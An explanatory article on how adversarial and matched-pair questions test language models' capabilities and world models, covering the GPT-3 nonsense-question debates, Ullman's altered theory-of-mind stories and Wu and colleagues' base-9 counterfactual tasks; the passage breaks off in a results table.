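# Adversarial questioning of language models: what their failures show, and what behaviour can prove about capability

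## What do "world model", "capability" and "understanding" mean for a language model?

Adversarial questioning of a language model means asking it questions that the questioner expects it to get wrong. A language model is a program that continues text, like the one behind ChatGPT, and an adversarial question might be an old riddle with one word changed, or nonsense phrased as a sensible question. People who doubt that these systems understand what they produce often cite the wrong answers. Their opponents reply with a different wording that gets a right answer out of the same model. The two sides agree on what the model wrote but disagree about what it is evidence of, and part of the problem is vocabulary. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report watching heated arguments in which it was unclear what the disagreement was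 about.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software samples one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 samples, and each one depends on the tokens sampled before it.

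Suppose a model is completing the text "The capital of Australia is", each city is one token, and the scores are 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne, with everything else negligible. At a temperature of 1, Canberra has a probability of about 71% and Sydney about 26%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model outputs Canberra every time. Someone who asks ten times at a temperature of 1 has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to post.

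The prompt, the text the model receives, changes the scores themselves. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies the model with only the function from tokens to scores. It treats the prompt, the temperature and the sampling procedure as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases for forgeries. Ordinary users see only some of these conditions. Companies often insert their own instructions before the user's first message, so two people who type the same question into two products may be drawing from different distributions even when the underlying model is the same.

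Reasoning models, which began with systems such as OpenAI's o1, generate a stretch of working before they give an answer. They sample this working token by token, as they do the answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it just because it has room for more working.

### A map and a list of routes

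Anna and Ben are new to a town with five landmarks. Anna has memorised directions from each landmark to each of the others, which makes twenty routes. Ben has learned the street plan and works out each route when someone asks. Nobody could tell the two apart by asking for those twenty routes. But when the council closes a bridge, Anna's directions still lead across it, while Ben finds a way round. Psychologists have long used this sort of contrast with animals. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recall Edward Tolman's 1948 report that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

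What Ben has and Anna lacks is a world model, an internal representation of the things in a domain and how they change, which a system uses to produce its answers. For a neural network, Li and colleagues turn part of that idea into criteria that an experimenter can check. Suppose a network has trained on nothing except written directions from the town. Cut it at some middle layer, and call the numbers it computes there its activations. The activations contain a world model if

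$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $w$ is the actual state of the town and the walker, $\alpha$ is the process that turns this state into text, and $f_1$ is the first part of the network, up to the cut. On the right, $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world, say the walker's position on a street plan. On the left, $g$ is a simple function that reads the same position off the activations. Both functions have to be simple. If $g$ could be as elaborate as one liked, it could do the navigating itself, and finding it would reveal little about the network.

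The criterion still admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the position directly from the text. If every line of the directions ended with a grid reference, for example, finding that reference inside the network would not show a learned world model. Plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough picture of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the model is "learned" in this sense. A world model is "emergent" if the task did not already require it, as the task of printing the walker's position would. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. It may also be only "local", holding for some inputs and failing for others, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose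 system.

Accuracy is deliberately not among these conditions. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers judge world models by behaviour, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Li and colleagues' criteria are weaker than the everyday idea of a world model in one respect, since they require only that the network represent the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model", in which someone can decode the state of the world from the activations, from a strong sense, in which the representation is also coherent, used by the network, and effective in unfamiliar situations. Real networks meet any of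 these criteria only approximately. Li and colleagues think many of them may combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb, in which case a silly answer could come from a rule of thumb rather than a fault in the world model.

"World model" also has a current use that has little to do with these disputes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses "language world model" to mean a whole system trained to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent's next action. In this sense, a system can be a world model whether or not it contains anything map-like.

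To check for a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, researchers need access to the network's activations, and they mainly use two tools. Van Duijn and colleagues explain both with a story from child psychology, in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and it ends up in a green one while he is out. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as where Maxi believes the chocolate is, from the activations. If the probe works, the information is present in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it. In a causal intervention, researchers edit the activations to see whether the output changes as they predicted. If changing the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps to produce the answer.

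In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. In an early example of an intervention, they fixed the unit at zero and the network wrote negative continuations; when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive ones. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model, though a very small and incomplete one, since it represents the reviewer's mood, which does not determine the next character on its own.

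Adversarial questions supply only behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's inputs and outputs. This evidence is convenient because anyone can gather it from any system, including commercial ones whose owners don't release the activations.

### Capability and understanding

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", though it takes them some work to explain what trying could mean for a network. To show why reliability matters, they imagine a system named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM could give any answer a good model has ever given, since no sequence of tokens has a probability of zero, but it would be absurd to say that this makes it able to do algebra.

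Technical papers use the same idea in their definitions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when the average score, over many questions and many prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a threshold on the probability of success to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. In the Australian example, the model names the capital 71% of the time at a temperature of 1, which may or may not meet such a threshold. At a temperature near zero it names the capital every time, although its internal scores are exactly the same. Whether it "can" name the capital therefore depends partly on which conditions count as suitable, and people who disagree about a model's failures have often not settled that first.

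Understanding is harder to define. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) starts from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. On one philosophical reading of this idea, a person who understands a system can work out what would have changed if some part of it had been different. Beyond that starting point, accounts differ on what understanding is. On ability-based accounts, it consists of what a system does across a range of tasks. On model-based accounts, it consists of something inside the system, such as a world model, and good performance is at best a sign of it.

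Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, which leaves out air resistance. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the real measurements include the drag that the formula omits. Somebody who equates understanding with test scores has to rank LOOK-UP higher, while somebody who cares about how the programs work inside will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance that LOOK-UP has only scattered instances of. If the table has entries for whole seconds only, a question about 2.5 seconds can also distinguish the programs without an inspection of their workings, since EQUATION returns about 31 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing.

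A person can therefore grant a capability and deny understanding without contradiction. LOOK-UP reliably predicts falls for the times in its table, which is a real but narrow capability. Someone who denies that it understands is making a claim about how it produces those predictions. Sceptics about language models often argue this way, accepting that a model answers examination questions but contending that nothing inside it corresponds to the subject. Others require more than the right internal structure, such as a causal history that connects the system to the things it talks about, or conscious experience, and for them no number of correct answers could be enough. Li and colleagues would rather drop the word "understands". They write that asking whether a network "understands" its input is "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings", whereas experiments can settle whether it has built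 a world model.

### The student who cheats and the student who panics

Cognitive scientists use the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge or procedure, and performance, its display on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with one student who passes an exam by copying a neighbour's answers and another who knows the material thoroughly but panics and fails. They also define both terms without crediting machines with knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

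Arguments from a model's answers infer either that it has a capability because it succeeded, or that it lacks one because it failed. Cheating is a counterexample to the first inference. In Harding and Sharadin's version for language models, a user tells the model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly but need not have added the numbers. A model can also succeed without the intended capability by memorising test items or using shortcuts, which are both harder to spot. Shortcuts are rules that give right answers on the test but fail where the intended ability would succeed. For example, Harding and Sharadin's vase inspector, Kevin, could separate Ming vases from forgeries perfectly by picking out the battered ones, provided that the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones.

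A student who panics in an exam may fail questions they could otherwise answer, so failure alone does not prove a lack of competence. No one has shown that language models get nervous, but other things can keep them from displaying a competence they have. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that extracts the answer from the output, and therefore treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. An extraction problem once made GPT-4 seem to have got worse at a coding task between updates. Harding and Sharadin cite work that traced the apparent decline to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not process correctly.

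Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers watch for the student who passes by cheating but tend to forget the one who knows the material and fails. They suspect that this comes from a decent wish not to read human qualities into machines, but they still regard it as a bias. The bias matters particularly for adversarial questioning, which relies heavily on inferring a lack of capability from failure. A wrong answer counts against a capability only to the extent that a capable model would seldom have given it. In the Australian example, the model answers Sydney about one time in four, even though it ranks Canberra first on every run.

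## What did nonsense questions show about GPT-3?

The argument over wrong answers first drew a large audience with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and initially opened only to selected users. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it wrote fluent English on almost any subject, but it had not been specially trained for conversation. To get an answer, users had to type the beginning of a document in which someone was answering questions, and the model continued it.

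In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker used the opening prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five sensible questions about topics such as presidents and baseball, each with a straight answer. GPT-3 did well on ordinary facts, such as how many eyes a giraffe has. Lacker guessed that some web page must mention giraffes' eyes, so he looked for questions too mundane to have their own page. He asked the model to compare the weights of objects, and it made one mistake in five, saying that a pencil was heavier than a toaster. He then tried questions that nobody would ask. GPT-3 said that his foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

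Some of GPT-3's wrong answers were partly right. Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1620, 1650 and 1700, and GPT-3 named James I, Richard Bennett and William Penn. The office did not exist yet, but all three men governed some part of colonial America at around the right time, and Lacker thought them good guesses. He also warned that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions, and that other people were getting better results by changing it. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, for example, added an instruction to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense.

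### Grape juice and bleach

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. In most of them, GPT-3 had to continue a short everyday story. In the best known, you pour yourself some cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They argued that GPT-3 had learned which words and phrases tend to go together, but nothing about drinks.

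*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists the full results, contains better evidence for this than the single story does. Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. With the temperature at zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three of GPT-3's continuations, and Marcus and Davis scored all three as successes. But a model that ends every story of this kind in disaster would also get these three right and the grape juice wrong, so the grape juice failure makes the successes much weaker evidence that GPT-3 could tell harmful drinks from harmless ones.

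The list has 157 tests, made from about 80 distinct examples that Summers-Stay mostly ran at two settings each. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and they call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the examples to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded every example that the game handled sensibly. They kept no record of how many they discarded, so the remaining 80 could have come from a hundred drafts or a thousand.

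Because every example on the list had already got an unreasonable continuation from AI Dungeon, the failure rate is useless, but GPT-3's success on 45% of the tests is more interesting. The game's version and settings may account for some of the difference. Chance accounts for some of it too, since GPT-3's results on the same story often differed between the two settings used to test it. In one story, a dinner-party host has a table too wide for the doorway. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half, and at the other setting it had the host take the table apart. The article printed the first answer. It also printed an answer about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, in which GPT-3 drifts into the history of a cremation association, although it had passed that test at the other setting. The article linked to the full list, which included the successes.

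Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the questions, so they did it themselves. When they added an introduction saying that some mixtures are dangerous and others are safe, and offered two options, GPT-3 correctly called the grape juice safe. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on the system, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-3 had learned about juice. The right answer could have been a lucky choice between two options, and its earlier wrong answer could have been a reaction to the story's ominous tone.

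### Egypt crosses the Golden Gate Bridge

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay the cognitive scientist published in The Economist in June 2022, includes nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 13, 2017. They also asked how many parts the Andromeda galaxy would break into if a grain of salt was dropped on it, and GPT-3 answered that it would break into an infinite number.

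Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless". He argued that GPT-3 had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text, and that when a question went beyond that text, it babbled with no sense that it was babbling. He thought most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text. He was arguing against the idea that such systems were close to consciousness, which he thought was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to that.

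The essay doesn't give the prompt or the settings. If the nine questions came from a single session, as the layout suggests, then each answer became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing. After one straight answer to an absurd question, the most likely continuation is another straight answer. Summers-Stay had already compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. It is difficult to tell from such an actor's lines what he does know. One of the nine questions, which asked for the record for walking across the English Channel, was not nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole way through the tunnel in 2015.

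Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied with a version of Cammarata's instruction. In the prompt, rictic told GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense, to answer those with "yo be real", and to answer questions about real events normally. Rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a sensible or a nonsense one, and posted the first and only transcript. GPT-3 flagged Hofstadter and Bender's questions and answered the real ones. This appears to refute the claim that the model couldn't tell its babbling from its other answers.

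Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, which would look the same as separating sense from nonsense if all the sensible questions were ordinary. He wrote a prompt that allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He then asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded from a very small sample that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance, but not reliably.

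Commenters under rictic's post found the same thing with the original prompt. One asked GPT-3 who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and how large a house the anarchist Lysander Spooner grew up in. GPT-3 called both questions nonsense, though they are sensible questions that are hard to answer.

Another commenter blamed the sampling, arguing that some of the bad replies were unlucky draws that stayed in the prompt and made later replies worse. The commenter reran the questions with a setting that generates 20 continuations and returns the one the model assigns the highest probability. Most of the false flags disappeared. GPT-3 now answered the Spooner question by saying that there was no record of the size of the house, which is much better than calling the question nonsense.

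The rerun also had errors. GPT-3 no longer wrongly flagged the question about the president's great-grandparents, but it named Amos and Abigail Harding, and Amos was a generation further back. It also flagged a question that it had got right in the earlier transcript, on whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. The rerun does show that one transcript at one setting is a poor measure of what GPT-3 could distinguish. That also applies to Rictic's favourable transcript, which was a single run at a single setting.

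### Counting the false alarms

Testing whether a model can recognise nonsense requires measuring both its hit rate, the share of nonsense questions it flags, and its false alarms, the sensible questions it flags. A program that replied "yo be real" to everything would catch all of Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense, but it would also flag every sensible question, so its perfect hit rate would not show that it could tell the two apart. With Lacker's prompt, in which every example had a straight answer, GPT-3 flagged neither sensible questions nor nonsense.

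The most careful counts are in Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). Sabeti extended Cammarata's prompt with more examples, set the temperature to zero, and asked each new question separately so that no answer could affect the next.

| Kind of question | Asked | Flagged as nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 10 | 0 |
| Less common or more complicated | 10 | 2 |
| Physically impossible feats | 6 | 0 |
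| Sensible but unknowable | 10 | 5 |
| Nonsense | 15 | 14 |

GPT-3 flagged 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones (7 out of 36), so it was about 4.8 times as likely to flag a nonsense question. Most of the false alarms came from unknowable questions, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Without those questions, the ratio rises to about 12.

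The details give mixed evidence about whether GPT-3 relied on superficial cues. It flagged as nonsense a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but answered the same question about a cow. It also flagged a question about how many eyes a foot has, but answered it for a chicken and a spider. Noticing strange words seems unlikely to explain this, since "pencil" and "foot" are as common as "cow". However, GPT-3 at first also flagged a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both questions beginning with "How" in the prompt were nonsense and added two sensible ones, after which GPT-3 stopped flagging the hard drive question (the table counts the corrected answer). GPT-3 seems to have been using the word "How" as a shortcut for identifying nonsense.

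Sabeti then rewrote the nonsense examples from the prompt as sensible questions and got six false alarms in eight tries, none of which are in the table. GPT-3 flagged a question about how to spackle a wall, it seems because the prompt had used "How do you sporkle a morgle?" as an example of nonsense. It also flagged every question about rainbows in Hawaii. With the same prompt, GPT-3 answered that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. It was right not to flag the question, since it is meaningful, but anything with a reasonable idea of what bulldozers and breadboxes are would have answered no.

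The token probabilities show more detail than the flags. When Sabeti used Cammarata's shorter prompt to ask how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave the token "yo" a probability of 36% and "A" 17.5%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks "yo", and the model seems to have spotted the nonsense. When Sabeti typed the "A" by hand, GPT-3 continued by saying that a quoit has two bonks. At a temperature of 1, more than one run in six would start with "A".

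### Why a warning makes the test easier

Another comment under rictic's post accepted the flags but disputed how much they showed. It argued that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a system trained on it should initially treat them as very unlikely and need strong evidence from a question itself to conclude that it is nonsense. Someone who knows what bridges and countries are has that evidence at once, while someone who doesn't is like a student in a difficult exam on an unfamiliar subject, who will hardly ever decide that a question is a trick. On this reading, Hofstadter's questions are a good test because they come without warning.

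Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. Let $N$ stand for the question being nonsense, $S$ for its being sensible, and $q$ for its wording:

$$\frac{P(N \mid q)}{P(S \mid q)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(q \mid N)}{P(q \mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the wording is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Suppose the system objects once it is 80% sure a question is nonsense, or at odds of 4 to 1. The commenter guessed that, without a warning, one question in 10,000 is nonsense. The starting odds are therefore 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio must reach 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000. After a warning, the commenter put the starting probability at about one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, so a ratio of 8 is enough.

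A simple trick can produce a ratio of 8. The commenter's example was to check whether a question mixes words from unrelated fields, as one about Obama and prime numbers does. If 40% of nonsense questions and 5% of sensible ones did so (figures chosen for illustration), the ratio would be 8. A warned system's estimate that the question is nonsense would then rise to 80%. An unwarned system's estimate would rise only from 0.01% to about 0.08%, and the system would answer as if the question made sense, so the test GPT-3 passed with a warning was much easier than the one it had failed without one.

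The same rule, applied to Sabeti's counts, gives the share of flags that are correct. If a third of the questions are nonsense, a ratio of 4.8 means that about 71% of flags are correct. If one in 10,000 is nonsense, GPT-3 would flag about 2,100 sensible questions for every nonsense question it caught. Ordinary users ask fewer unknowable questions than Sabeti did, so they would see fewer false flags than this, but they would still turn the feature off.

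The argument does not establish that a model would need understanding to pass the harder test. Five simple tricks with a ratio of 8 each would multiply to about 33,000 if they were independent, which is nearly enough. The starting probabilities are also guesses. Moreover, a model can recognise nonsense without objecting to it. GPT-3 was continuing a document, and if every earlier question in the document got a straight answer, another straight answer is the more likely continuation, even if the model's activations mark the question as absurd. Other commenters pressed this point. The first commenter replied that predicting human text includes predicting when a human would object, which is true, but humans in a quiz transcript don't always object either.

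Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no sense at all of its own babbling was too strong, because GPT-3 could tell some nonsense questions from sensible ones when warned about them. His weaker claim, that users who asked only easy questions were overrating it, holds up quite well, since GPT-3 made the distinction crudely and was easily misled by a word like "How".

### Did bigger models fix it?

Hofstadter's essay appeared during a public dispute over scale between Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander. Marcus had argued in the 2020 article that GPT-3 made the same kinds of mistake as GPT-2 despite having about a hundred times more training data, so more data would not produce a reliable model of the world. Alexander argued that the technology was on a clear path to human-level AI. He took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the *Bloviator* article, ran them on the 2022 version, and got four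 right answers, one questionable and one wrong. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, correctly objected that someone who retests only the failures can find improvement but never deterioration. Such a retest can also show improvement where there is none. If a model gets each prompt right half the time, about half of its failures from one run will come out right on the next. Davis and Marcus reran 80 examples, including the old successes, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that six frogs on a log become seven when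 two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

Their own comparison, however, favours the 2020 version. In 2020 they did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 they marked an answer as flawed for doing so. They failed another 2022 answer, about a diner with soup and no spoon, only because it also suggested asking for a fork. They also acknowledge that the 2022 version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stayed on the subject. A tally of successes and failures hardly shows this change, because sawing a door in half and asking for a fork both count as failures.

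Some critics suspected that OpenAI was patching the published failures. Mind Matters (2022) reran several of Marcus and Davis's prompts in March, got sensible answers, and concluded that GPT-3 had either trained on the questions or, more likely, been given answers by human labellers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discussed the same suspicion. If OpenAI had patched the whole published list, though, Davis and Marcus should have seen a score far above 50% three months later. OpenAI may have fixed a few famous examples, but the answers alone can't show whether it did.

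Later models mostly answered these questions correctly. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, LessWrong users reported that it got Hofstadter and Bender's examples right with no warning in the prompt. In a more recent informal test, the free version answered that a jelly bean would bounce off a violin and that a grain of salt would have no effect on the Andromeda galaxy. By then the questions had been online long enough to be in the training data, along with many explanations of what was wrong with them. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT no longer accepts those particular absurdities, but weaker evidence about absurdities in general. Much newer models have given wrong answers to a new question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

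Alexander's expectation has held up better than Marcus's on the errors they were arguing about. It is less clear that scale caused the improvement, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human judgements of its answers, and people who rate answers presumably prefer those that point out nonsense. In his formal prediction, Alexander did not specify how models would improve. According to a collection of his remarks headed *Douglas Hofstadter*, he put 97% on someone producing a deep-learning language model before 2030 that even Marcus would admit was significantly better.

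Hofstadter publicly changed his mind in a podcast interview in June 2023. He said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse human beings soon. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which excerpts the interview, he had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014. He was troubled by the design of the networks, in which signals pass in only one direction. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a design, and added, "that just shows that I'm naive". He did not revisit the nine questions.

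## How is a question built so that a wrong answer is informative?

Most of the questions in the GPT-3 dispute had no comparison question. When GPT-3 wrote that the grape-juice drinker died, it may have lacked knowledge about drinks, followed the ominous tone of the story, or sampled an unlucky token. A matched pair, which is two versions of a question that differ only in the feature under test, helps to separate such explanations. In the example of Anna and Ben's town, asking Anna for directions before and after the bridge closes creates a matched pair. Directions are about as hard to work out after the closure as before it, so if she gave good directions before and now sends people over the closed bridge, she was probably reciting routes.

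This inference only works if the altered version is no harder than the original. Suppose that a system with the general skill gets 10% of the altered questions wrong, and a system that has memorised the familiar ones gets 90% wrong. The memoriser is then nine times as likely to give a wrong answer. If the alteration also makes the question harder, so that the skilled system fails half the time, the ratio drops to 1.8 and a wrong answer is very weak evidence of memorisation. The model also needs to pass the familiar version, which rules out the possibilities that it doesn't know the subject or answers in a format that the scorer can't read.

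### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

An early dispute of this kind concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists test it in children with stories in which somebody believes something false. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. A child who can keep track of other people's beliefs will say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

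In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to several language models and compared the probabilities they assigned to different endings. GPT-3.5 did best. It assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" as what she sees when she opens it. Kosinski concluded that models of the time could handle such stories about as well as nine-year-olds.

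In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave GPT-3.5 altered versions of two of Kosinski's stories. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then John comes back. GPT-3.5 had correctly said that John would think the cat was in the basket. Each of Ullman's changes should prevent the character's false belief, or at least remove the reason for it.

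| What Ullman changed | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
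| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The changes are small, and none should confuse a reader who is following what the characters know. A few make the stories a little odd. If the bag is transparent, there is no reason to mention that Sam reads the label, and a reader who assumes that every detail matters could take the sentence as a hint. In the last story, Ullman also changed a sentence so that neither man knows what happened "when they were away", which a hasty reader might take to mean that Mark has missed something. A test on people would show how many make these mistakes, but Ullman relied on earlier research showing that young children understand when someone can see into a container.

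Ullman also found that the results depended on how he asked. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5's answer was that Sam believed it held chocolate. But when the text went on to say that she was delighted to have found the bag and loved eating its contents, the answer became popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had originally reported chocolate for this ending as well, a mistake he traced to a double space in his prompt. If an extra space can flip the answer, neither the model's theory of mind nor the experiment is very robust, which is a reason to test many wordings.

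Ullman expected some readers to dismiss the altered stories as outliers. He answers them by imagining a machine that gets 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average these results and say that it had mastered multiplication to better than 99%, because the one failure suggests that it has no general method. He is right that an average can hide an important failure, but his questions aren't matched for difficulty. Plenty of people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. His stories are better evidence, since working out what Mark believes about a cat he has just moved is no harder than working out what John believes.

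Kosinski built such controls into his later paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). For each of 40 false-belief stories, he added three nearly identical ones in which the character knows the truth. He then reversed all four, for example by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. A model got credit for a set only if it answered all eight stories correctly. Someone guessing between two options would do that about once in 256 tries. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the sets and GPT-4 solved 75%.

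The effect Ullman found therefore shrank a good deal in one generation of models but did not vanish. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 collection of tests on which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but warns that many of these tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. It also reports that GPT-4 passed a test based on a standard story about what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when the story was reworded. Ullman's stories have been online for more than three years, so they are no longer much use for testing new models. He anticipated this problem and declined to publish a program that would generate more stories, because developers could train a model on its output. In a footnote, he apologises to future researchers for publishing even these stories.

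### Addition in base 9

Changing a task's rules can produce many matched pairs. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that language models did well on and changed one rule in each. In the simplest, the model adds two two-digit numbers in ordinary base 10 or another base. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so 10 means nine. To add 47 and 35 in base 9, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 83. Someone who forgot about the base would write 82.

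GPT-4 correctly answered all 1,000 base-10 sums and 23.4% of the 1,000 base-9 sums. When Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it correctly answered 98.2% of the base-10 sums and 38.6% of the base-9 sums.

To check whether GPT-4 understood base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 50 follows 48. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the highest digit, so the model had to carry, and half used numbers ending in 0. GPT-4 got 90% right. Even if all 20 errors fell on the 100 questions that needed a carry, it still carried correctly 80% of the time. A two-digit sum needs at most two carries, so carrying errors at this rate would leave about 64% of the sums right. GPT-4 got only 23.4% right, so misunderstanding the notation doesn't explain most of its failures.

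It is harder to rule out that base 9 is simply more difficult. Wu and colleagues kept only base-9 sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so they all involve a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 don't. The two sets are therefore slightly unequal, but this can't matter much, because GPT-4 also got the base-10 sums with carries right.

The other bases are better evidence against the difficulty explanation. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 got 82.3% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 38.4% in base 11. Adding in base 8 is not noticeably easier than adding in base 9, and base 8 is further from the base 10 most of us use every day. But programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both appear far more often in text on the internet. GPT-4 seems to have scored higher in bases that are more common in text, as one would expect if it was partly recalling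 answers. Its base-8 score also fell to 60.2% when it worked step by step, and a system that was already using the right steps shouldn't get worse by writing them down.

Five of the tasks show how much the drop varied. The figures are GPT-4's scores with the step-by-step instruction, and the last column shows how often it passed a check of whether it understood the new rule.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Rule check |
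|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
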